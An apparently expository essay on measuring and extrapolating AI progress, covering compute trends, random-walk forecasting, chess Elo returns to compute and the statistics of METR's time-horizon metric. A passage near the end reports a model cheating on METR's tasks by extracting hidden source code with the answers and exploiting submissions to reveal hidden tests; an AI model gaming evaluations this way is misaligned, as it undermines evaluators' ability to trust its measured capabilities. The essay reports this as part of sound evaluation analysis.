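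The doubling time is shorter both from 2012 to 2017 and in the following years than over the whole period, because the lines for the two shorter periods do not join up. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 operations, and the line for the following years starts at about 5×10^19, twenty times lower. A single line through all the points is flatter than either part because it has to fit both sides of this drop. The drop probably reflects which models are in the dataset more than any reduction in the computing power developers used, because a few enormous game-playing systems raise the end of the earlier line.

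Sevilla and his co-authors prefer to separate the models into two trends. In their account, AlphaGo in late 2015 began a series of large-scale models that big companies trained with ten to a hundred times as much compute as other models of the time. The compute used for these large-scale models doubled about every 10 months, while the compute used for the rest kept doubling every 5 to 6 months. They say they are not confident in the distinction, because they picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a numerical cutoff that matched their choice. The doubling time for large-scale models changes little under two looser cutoffs, from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, but there are few of these models, and for one version of the fit the 95 percent interval runs from 7.9 to 25.6 months.

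These differences compound quickly. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth by a factor of about 200,000. With 5.7 months the factor is about 1,500, and with 10 months it is 64.

The research organisation Epoch AI published the most recent estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026). It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those among the most capable at their release) has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The current figure is close to the 2022 one, although it covers only language models and follows the five largest at each date.

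Epoch AI also estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is about the annual growth in training compute. Measured in doublings, roughly three-quarters of that growth therefore came from spending more money, and only a quarter from the kind of progress that Moore's law describes.

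A newer model does not necessarily take more compute to train. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. A trend line through the largest training runs therefore differs from one through the best models. It also includes only the runs that outsiders know about, and Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as a possible reason for the apparent slowdown among large-scale systems.

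### A trend as a random walk

Least squares treats each reading as a point on a fixed line plus an error of its own. If a price is unusually low one year, the model expects it to return to the line the next year. Prices of technologies rarely behave like this, since a factory that has found a cheaper process keeps it. Farmer and Lafond therefore treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

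y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, negative if the technology gets cheaper) and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's value of y.

This changes how one makes a forecast. It now starts from the latest reading, however far that is from any fitted line. The estimate of the drift is the average of the last m yearly changes, and when one adds these up, all the readings in between cancel:

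μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m))/m.

Only the first and last readings matter, because in a random walk the readings in between add no information. If the errors were independent, ignoring those readings would waste information.

The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + μ̂τ, and its error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ).

The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The τ future shocks contribute K² each. Altogether,

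variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

At short horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Not knowing the drift contributes an equal amount at τ = m, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and contributes more than the shocks after that. Forecasters must also estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and gives the errors a Student t distribution, with fatter tails than a normal one.

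Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available by then. They started with cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They used every run of six yearly costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size.

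They attributed the excess to shocks that persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They therefore replaced n_t with v_t + θv_(t−1), where v_t is a fresh shock each year and θ sets how much of last year's shock carries over. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors match the real ones at almost every horizon, and their distribution matches too. But they chose this value because it matched the errors. A weighted average of the values estimated from the individual technologies is only 0.25, and their tests reject that value. The higher value may partly reflect something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time.

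The results are encouraging for extending trends, because forecasts improved as the record behind them grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, about as much as one would expect if the drift were constant. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, which removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to remove, so errors for a technology that only looks promising are probably somewhat larger. Even among the 53 that remained, progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

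### An error band for transistors

Their data include 38 years of transistor costs, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. The cost therefore halved about every 17 months. With persistent shocks, the variance of the error becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

For a forecast 10 years ahead, using 37 yearly changes, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. With θ at 0.63, A* is 32.1. Dividing A* by 1 + θ² gives 22.9, whose square root is 4.79. Multiplying that by K gives a standard error of 1.15.

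The central forecast is a fall of 5.0 in the logarithm, so transistors should become e⁵, or about 148, times cheaper. Two standard errors are 2.3, a factor of 10 in either direction, so the band runs from 15 to about 1,500 times cheaper. The band is this wide even though the trend is one of the steadiest in technology, with almost four decades of data. If the shocks did not persist, it would still run from 27 to about 820 times cheaper. With six yearly changes on record instead of 37, the term τ + τ²/m would be 26.7, more than twice its value here. Most AI trends have a record about that short.

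Farmer and Lafond tested costs, and training compute and test scores may not have the same kind of shocks. I still expect the main lesson to apply, which is that the error band around an extended trend widens even if the trend never breaks.

A plot of cost against time also doesn't show what makes the cost fall. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially with time, as in the generalised Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. The two laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially. Plotting computer performance against time raises the same issue.

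### Elo ratings

Chess has one of the longest records of how performance responds to computing power. Performance there is measured by the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. After the game, A's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is the actual score and k is a constant such as 20. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. With k = 20, winning raises the lower rating by 15 points, and losing reduces it by 5. Over many games, the ratings settle where actual scores match expected ones.

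Rearranging the formula gives

log₁₀(E/(1 − E)) = (R_A − R_B)/400.

If there are no draws, E is the probability of winning and E/(1 − E) is the odds. A difference in rating is the base-10 logarithm of the odds, multiplied by 400. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every 120 points or so doubles the odds. The formula for E is the same logistic function used in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test item, and the zero of the rating scale is also arbitrary.

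### What ten times the computing buys

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of 31 chess programs with the number of positions each could examine per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. In Go, it was associated with 246 more points, but the 104 observations are scattered much more widely around the fitted line. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had used an estimate of 200 points when planning its hardware.

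The returns look like this because a chess program searches through possible continuations, and the number of continuations multiplies with every turn it looks ahead. If each player had 10 possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead would mean searching 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean searching a million. Each extra turn would then take ten times the computing power. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power. Real programs skip most of the bad moves, so each extra turn multiplies the computing power they need by a smaller factor.

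Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvements in performance require exponential increases in computing power. For chess, this conclusion depends on measuring performance in rating points. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which corresponds to odds of 10^(242/400), or about 4 to 1, against an otherwise equal program. Twice the computing power gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow as a power of computing power, with an exponent of 0.6. From 1957 to 2019, the ratings of chess programs rose linearly, by an average of 37.6 points a year, so their odds against an opponent of constant strength grew exponentially, doubling every 3.2 years.

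The paper also tries a power law, by fitting the logarithm of the rating to the logarithm of computing power, and gets an exponent of 0.05. That number has little meaning because it depends on where the rating scale starts. Around a rating of 2000, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05. If Elo had started everyone 1,000 points higher, the same program would have a rating of 3000 and the exponent would be about 0.035.

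Weather forecasting makes a better test, because forecast errors are measured in degrees and an error of zero means a perfect forecast. Thompson and colleagues found that the average error in the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power, from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The diminishing returns here are in the forecasts themselves. Their power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by 8 percent, fits the data almost as well, with an R² of 0.92 against 0.94 for the straight line. After nine more tenfold increases, however, the straight line would reach an error of zero, which is impossible in practice, while the power law would still leave about 1.5 degrees.

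The figure of 242 points probably includes more than the effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that variation in computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings. The remaining 12 percent probably doesn't capture the full contribution of better algorithms, because algorithms improved over the same decades as hardware, and a regression on computing power counts any improvement that happened alongside as part of its effect. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors a few years later. As evidence that computing power causes better performance, they point to engineers' own experiments and to the huge sums that organisations have paid for it. This is convincing evidence that more computing power improves performance,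 but it doesn't establish by how much. The Deep Blue team's estimate of 200 points seems a safer guide, since it concerned speeding up one kind of machine.

The ratings also combine two sets, one based on games against people up to 2006 and the other on games between computers after that. Elo ratings only measure differences between players who are connected through games, so an error in linking the two sets would shift all the later ratings up or down together and change the slope.

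### Draws and perfect play

Draws weaken the link between ratings and odds. A player who wins 60 percent of games and loses 40 percent has a score of 0.6, and so does one who wins 20 percent and draws the rest. Both are rated 70 points above their opponent, even though the first has odds of 3 to 2 and the second never loses.

This matters more as play improves. Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose a strong program manages to draw a share d of its games against a perfect player and loses the others. The perfect player's score is 1 − d/2, which puts it

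400 · log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

points ahead. For d = 0.5, the lead is 191 points. For d = 0.9 it is 35, and for d = 0.98 it is 7. No amount of extra computing power could increase the lead over that opponent, because the perfect player has no mistakes left to remove.

The line of 242 points per tenfold increase must therefore flatten somewhere, but the 31 programs typically lie about 180 points from it, so they give little indication of where. Flattening could mean that programs are running out of mistakes to correct, or that they still differ greatly in understanding but draw anyway, and ratings alone cannot distinguish the two. Starting games from unbalanced positions would produce fewer draws and larger rating gaps between the same programs, so ratings at the top depend partly on how people set up the games.

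### The argument that AI progress is linear

Some people use the same reasoning to reject the claim that AI progress is exponential. Capability, they say, grows with the logarithm of the resources that go into a model, and the resources grow exponentially. If computing power is C = C₀ · 2^(t/d) and capability is a + b · log₂ C, then

capability = a + b · log₂ C₀ + (b/d) · t,

which is a straight line on an ordinary chart. Its slope depends on the doubling time d, so slower growth in resources would mean slower progress, but progress would not stop. Supporters of the argument think this explains why people keep announcing a plateau. They expected exponential improvement, and steady improvement disappoints them.

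Some evidence fits this well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But "resources" has to include better algorithms as well as hardware. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that a translation model needed 61 times less training compute to match one from three years earlier. People therefore often speak of effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

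A language model's loss is a more direct measure of what computing power buys. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. Suppose that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05:

loss = c · C^(−0.05).

Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Using a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by 21 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

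If compute grows 5-fold a year, the loss falls by 7.7 percent a year, and a model family that starts at 3.00 goes to 2.77, 2.55, 2.36 and 2.17 over four years. This looks almost like a straight line, although it is an exponential decline with a halving time of 8.6 years. Power laws with small exponents are hard to tell apart from logarithms, since C^(−0.05) is close to 1 − 0.05 · ln C until C has grown a great deal. They were also indistinguishable in the weather data. If text is partly unpredictable, the loss also has a floor, and only the part above it can shrink.

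Loss is not the same as capability, and neither is a rating. Ten times the compute here lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.67, which raises the model's typical probability for the next word from 5.0 to 6.9 percent. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, so this modest-looking improvement multiplies the probability of a 100-word passage by about 10^14. Neither figure shows whether the model can now write a working program.

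Equal gains in rating can also differ in practical importance. For a chess program rated 2700, another 242 points could be enough to beat the world champion. A program rated 3500 already beats every human, so the same gain would only improve its results against other programs. Anyone who cares about what a system can be used for has to look at particular thresholds, which the rating scale does not mark.

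People who think progress is exponential often have economic value in mind, and revenue from AI has grown roughly exponentially. Those who disagree reply that sales of any successful new product grow this way at first, whether or not the product is improving. They also argue that the logarithm of compute is a better scale because it gives the simplest description. On many tests, a model's success rate rises along an S-curve when plotted against log compute, and the curves for different tests have similar widths. I find this only partly persuasive, because test designers choose the mix of easy and hard questions, which largely determines the curve's width. Choosing a scale because it gives a simple description is also a matter of convenience, like the choice between rating points and odds in chess.

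If capability depends only on effective compute, models first reach each milestone at some level of compute, whether capability is measured in rating points, odds or dollars. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect how long a milestone takes to reach. A tenfold increase in effective compute takes 17 months if it grows 5-fold a year and 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold, and the slower rate lengthens the wait for any milestone beyond today's models in the same proportion.

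## How METR's time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Human time is a more familiar unit than chess ratings or a language model's loss, which give little idea of what people could use a system for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at 59 minutes.

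The hour in that figure is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be more than a collection of short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

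### Tasks and human times

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. Another 66 tasks, called SWAA, are single steps that take seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The last 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems rated at 8 hours each. A program scores every task.

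To find the human times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the AI agents, with bonuses for success and for speed. METR's own staff timed the very short tasks. For the original suite of 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If nobody attempted the task or every attempt failed, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

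METR's data on human completion times is weakest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 in its new suite, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. The task lengths that matter most for the newest models are therefore mostly estimates.

Even the measured times are biased, in both directions. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The average leaves out anyone who gives up, even after ten hours, so the recorded time for a hard task is probably shorter than a typical professional would need. On the other hand, METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project, which slows them down. Kwa and colleagues found that on a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR therefore describes a 2-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or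 a freelancer.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. These objections cast more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the growth rate. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting the error would lower the whole line by 2.3 doublings without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That probably happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, for which annotators had guessed the human times. The annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short. The doubling time for models from 2024 was about 70 days, compared with 104 on METR's own tasks.

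### From success rates to a horizon

A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at human level. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours, so an attempt that reaches most of that score still counts as a failure.

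METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is a task's human time, the model's probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where h and β are two constants for that model. This is the curve of item response theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from human time and isn't estimated from the models' own successes and failures. Human time is a fairly good guide to difficulty on these tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 in size between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate.

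The formula is simpler when written as odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

When the task length t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds if β is 1 and divides them by about 1.5 if β is 0.6.

A computer finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood,

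Σ w · (S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over all tasks and S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

The same two constants give the horizon for any other success rate. Solving the odds formula for t gives

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

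For a success rate of 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 therefore has an 80 percent horizon of

12 · (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 12 · 0.099 = 1.2 hours.

Its curve predicts success on 98 percent of one-minute tasks, 82 percent of one-hour tasks, and 37 percent of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. The curve's constants are illustrative but close to the real ones for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

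The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can vary a lot between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the original suite, a record at the time, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless found almost the same doubling time for the two horizons up to early 2025, 212 and 213 days.

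A 50 percent success rate near the horizon is also an average over tasks with very different results. Among the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, always fails another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

### The series and its doubling times

METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to see how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

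METR corrected an error in the fitting procedure on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The first seven rows of the table predate the correction, so they aren't strictly comparable with the last two.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
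| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After |
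| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range | After |

Finally, METR fits a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. With the original suite, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249. METR's January 2026 comparison gives the doubling time for both suites and three starting dates. All these figures predate the correction.

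| Models released from | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't test the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 197-day figure combines new results with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The value for GPT-2 also depends on an assumption. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's setup for the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all of them because the more capable GPT-3 had scored zero.

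The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, which could mean that growth has sped up or that a few recent models happen to lie above a steady trend. The 2024 figure is based on the fewest models, and Kwa and colleagues warned that the trend for models from 2024 alone wasn't robust enough to extrapolate.

METR was more confident in the slope of the long-run line than in any single model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, all models look better, and an error they share shifts the line without changing its slope. But errors aren't always shared. When METR changed the suite, the first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out 29 months apart. The old estimates give 4.7 doublings over that period and the new ones 5.9, so the average doubling time drops from 6.2 months to 4.9, although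 neither model has changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

### Why fewer failures can mean a shorter horizon

Barry, a researcher at METR, explained the March correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR's program had been maximising ten times the log-likelihood minus β². The β² term is a penalty of the kind statisticians often add to keep estimates from becoming extreme, which is called regularization. It made every curve slightly too flat.

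A flatter curve still has to pass close to the results, so it pivots around a point somewhere among the tasks. A strong model succeeds more than half the time at that point, so flattening its curve moves the 50 percent mark further to the right and lengthens its horizon. A weak model succeeds less than half the time there, so its horizon gets shorter. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones. But a fall of 20 percent is only about a third of a doubling, so the doubling times from January are probably only a little too short.

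Barry changed every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Through the same mechanism, this lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change can only improve its record. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there makes a steep curve very unlikely. For example, a curve with a 50 percent horizon of 9 hours and a β of 0.95 gives a 1 in 395 chance of failing a one-minute task. A less steep curve, with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, gives a 1 in 53 chance. Both horizons are roughly right, but if the model has failed a few very easy tasks, the second curve explains those failures much better.

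The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours, where both predict success on a little over 60 percent of tasks. Beyond that point the flatter curve is higher, and the suite has too few long tasks to rule it out. Careless mistakes on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and so lengthen the 50 percent horizon. When Barry removes those mistakes, the steeper curve fits, and it reaches 50 percent at 9 hours. The effect is large only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

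Barry tried several ways around the problem. One was to cap the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Other methods used curves with thicker tails, gave all models the same slope, or took a rolling average of success rates over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 50 percent horizon from these methods was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the 80 percent horizons differed by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon, by up to 35 percent.

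To compare methods, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the results for the missing family. The logistic curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions. With this method, Barry's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. This is arguably a better estimate than the official 12 hours, because estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

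### Noisy human times and a handful of public tasks

Barry also estimated how inaccurate the human times are, by comparing different people's times for the same task and by comparing researchers' estimates with later measurements. About 80 percent of times from a single attempt are within a factor of 3 of the task's true human time, and about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of 4.

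Such errors bias the measured horizons. Because the suite contains far more short tasks than long ones, a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated. The longest tasks are therefore easier than they look, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do them. Errors lower 80 percent horizons, however, because when a long task is recorded as a short one, models fail where the curve predicts success.

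A simple check is to treat every task longer than 8 hours as if it took exactly 8. This lowered recent 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. A more elaborate method, SIMEX, adds extra random errors to the human times, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding errors about as large as the existing ones raised the fitted horizon by about 56 percent. Dividing the official figure by the same factor gives 7 hours and 38 minutes. But the added errors raised the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent, and Barry wouldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60 percent.

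The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most half of its attempts at each of four of the five RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed three of these four every time and the other in 86 percent of attempts.

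A model that had seen the solutions in training would show the same pattern. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those in RE-Bench. The model also does unusually well on other problems that, like RE-Bench tasks, involve optimising something. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result. This seems the most likely explanation because so few tasks are involved.

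Using only private tasks and correcting for noise lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 hours and 20 minutes, just inside the official interval of 5 to 66 hours. This is 1.2 doublings below the official estimate, or three and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days and five months at 131 days. An error of that size matters little for a trend that covers several years, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether the latest model is ahead of the trend. These corrections affect the newest models most, so applying them would make recent growth look slower.

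### The end of the suite

METR can only locate the 50 percent point if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little to bound the model's ability from above. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate. The new long tasks had just lowered that ratio from 4.4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement lasted about one generation of models. David Rein of METR described the new measurement as "extremely noisy."

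In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more and, as Barry notes, none takes more than 30 hours. A figure of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of what the suite can reliably measure and gives little idea of how far beyond that limit the model is.

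When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

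| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which would take 13 months at the doubling time since 2024 or 20 months at the doubling time since 2023. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, far longer than any task in the suite. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A suite with many more long tasks would have given narrower intervals, but METR would still have had to decide how to treat the cheating.

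The suite also lacks very messy work. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about equally fast on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the trend extends to messier work, but weaker evidence for work messier than anything in the suite.

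After June 2026, METR began to rely on other tests. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, in July it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI agents stop being cheaper than human work for achieving a given improvement. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and an assessment of a set of conceptual arguments.

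On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements, which use a new suite of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as far longer than the old ones and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives second-hand figures from a report by The Information: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is between the January figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. On the old suite, estimates were often wrong by a factor of 2 or more, so the new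 suite may have extended the measurements' range more than it improved their accuracy.

Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", while all models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are still too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

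## Rival curves through the same time horizons

METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of its time horizons, and the line fits well. Other curves also fit nearly the same points, but some level off within a year or two and others bend upwards.

### Exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the time horizons of frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025: an exponential, a straight line, which rises by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they used. The other two fitted poorly.

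Three of the models are enough to show why. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of about 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of 59 minutes. Each curve has two constants, so it can pass exactly through both points. Each curve then gives a time horizon for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023.

| Curve through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Horizon for GPT-4 |
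|---|---|
| Straight line in minutes | 40 minutes |
| Hyperbola, K/(t₀ − t) | 6 seconds |
| Exponential | 5.2 minutes |
| METR's measurement on the original suite | 5.4 minutes |

The hyperbola would also have become infinite about 30 hours after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Kwa and colleagues considered curves with more constants than an exponential but thought that, with only 11 frontier models, these would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. One was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it can never fit the data worse. Another was the logistic curve, which eventually levels off. They wrote that without any sign of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau will come.

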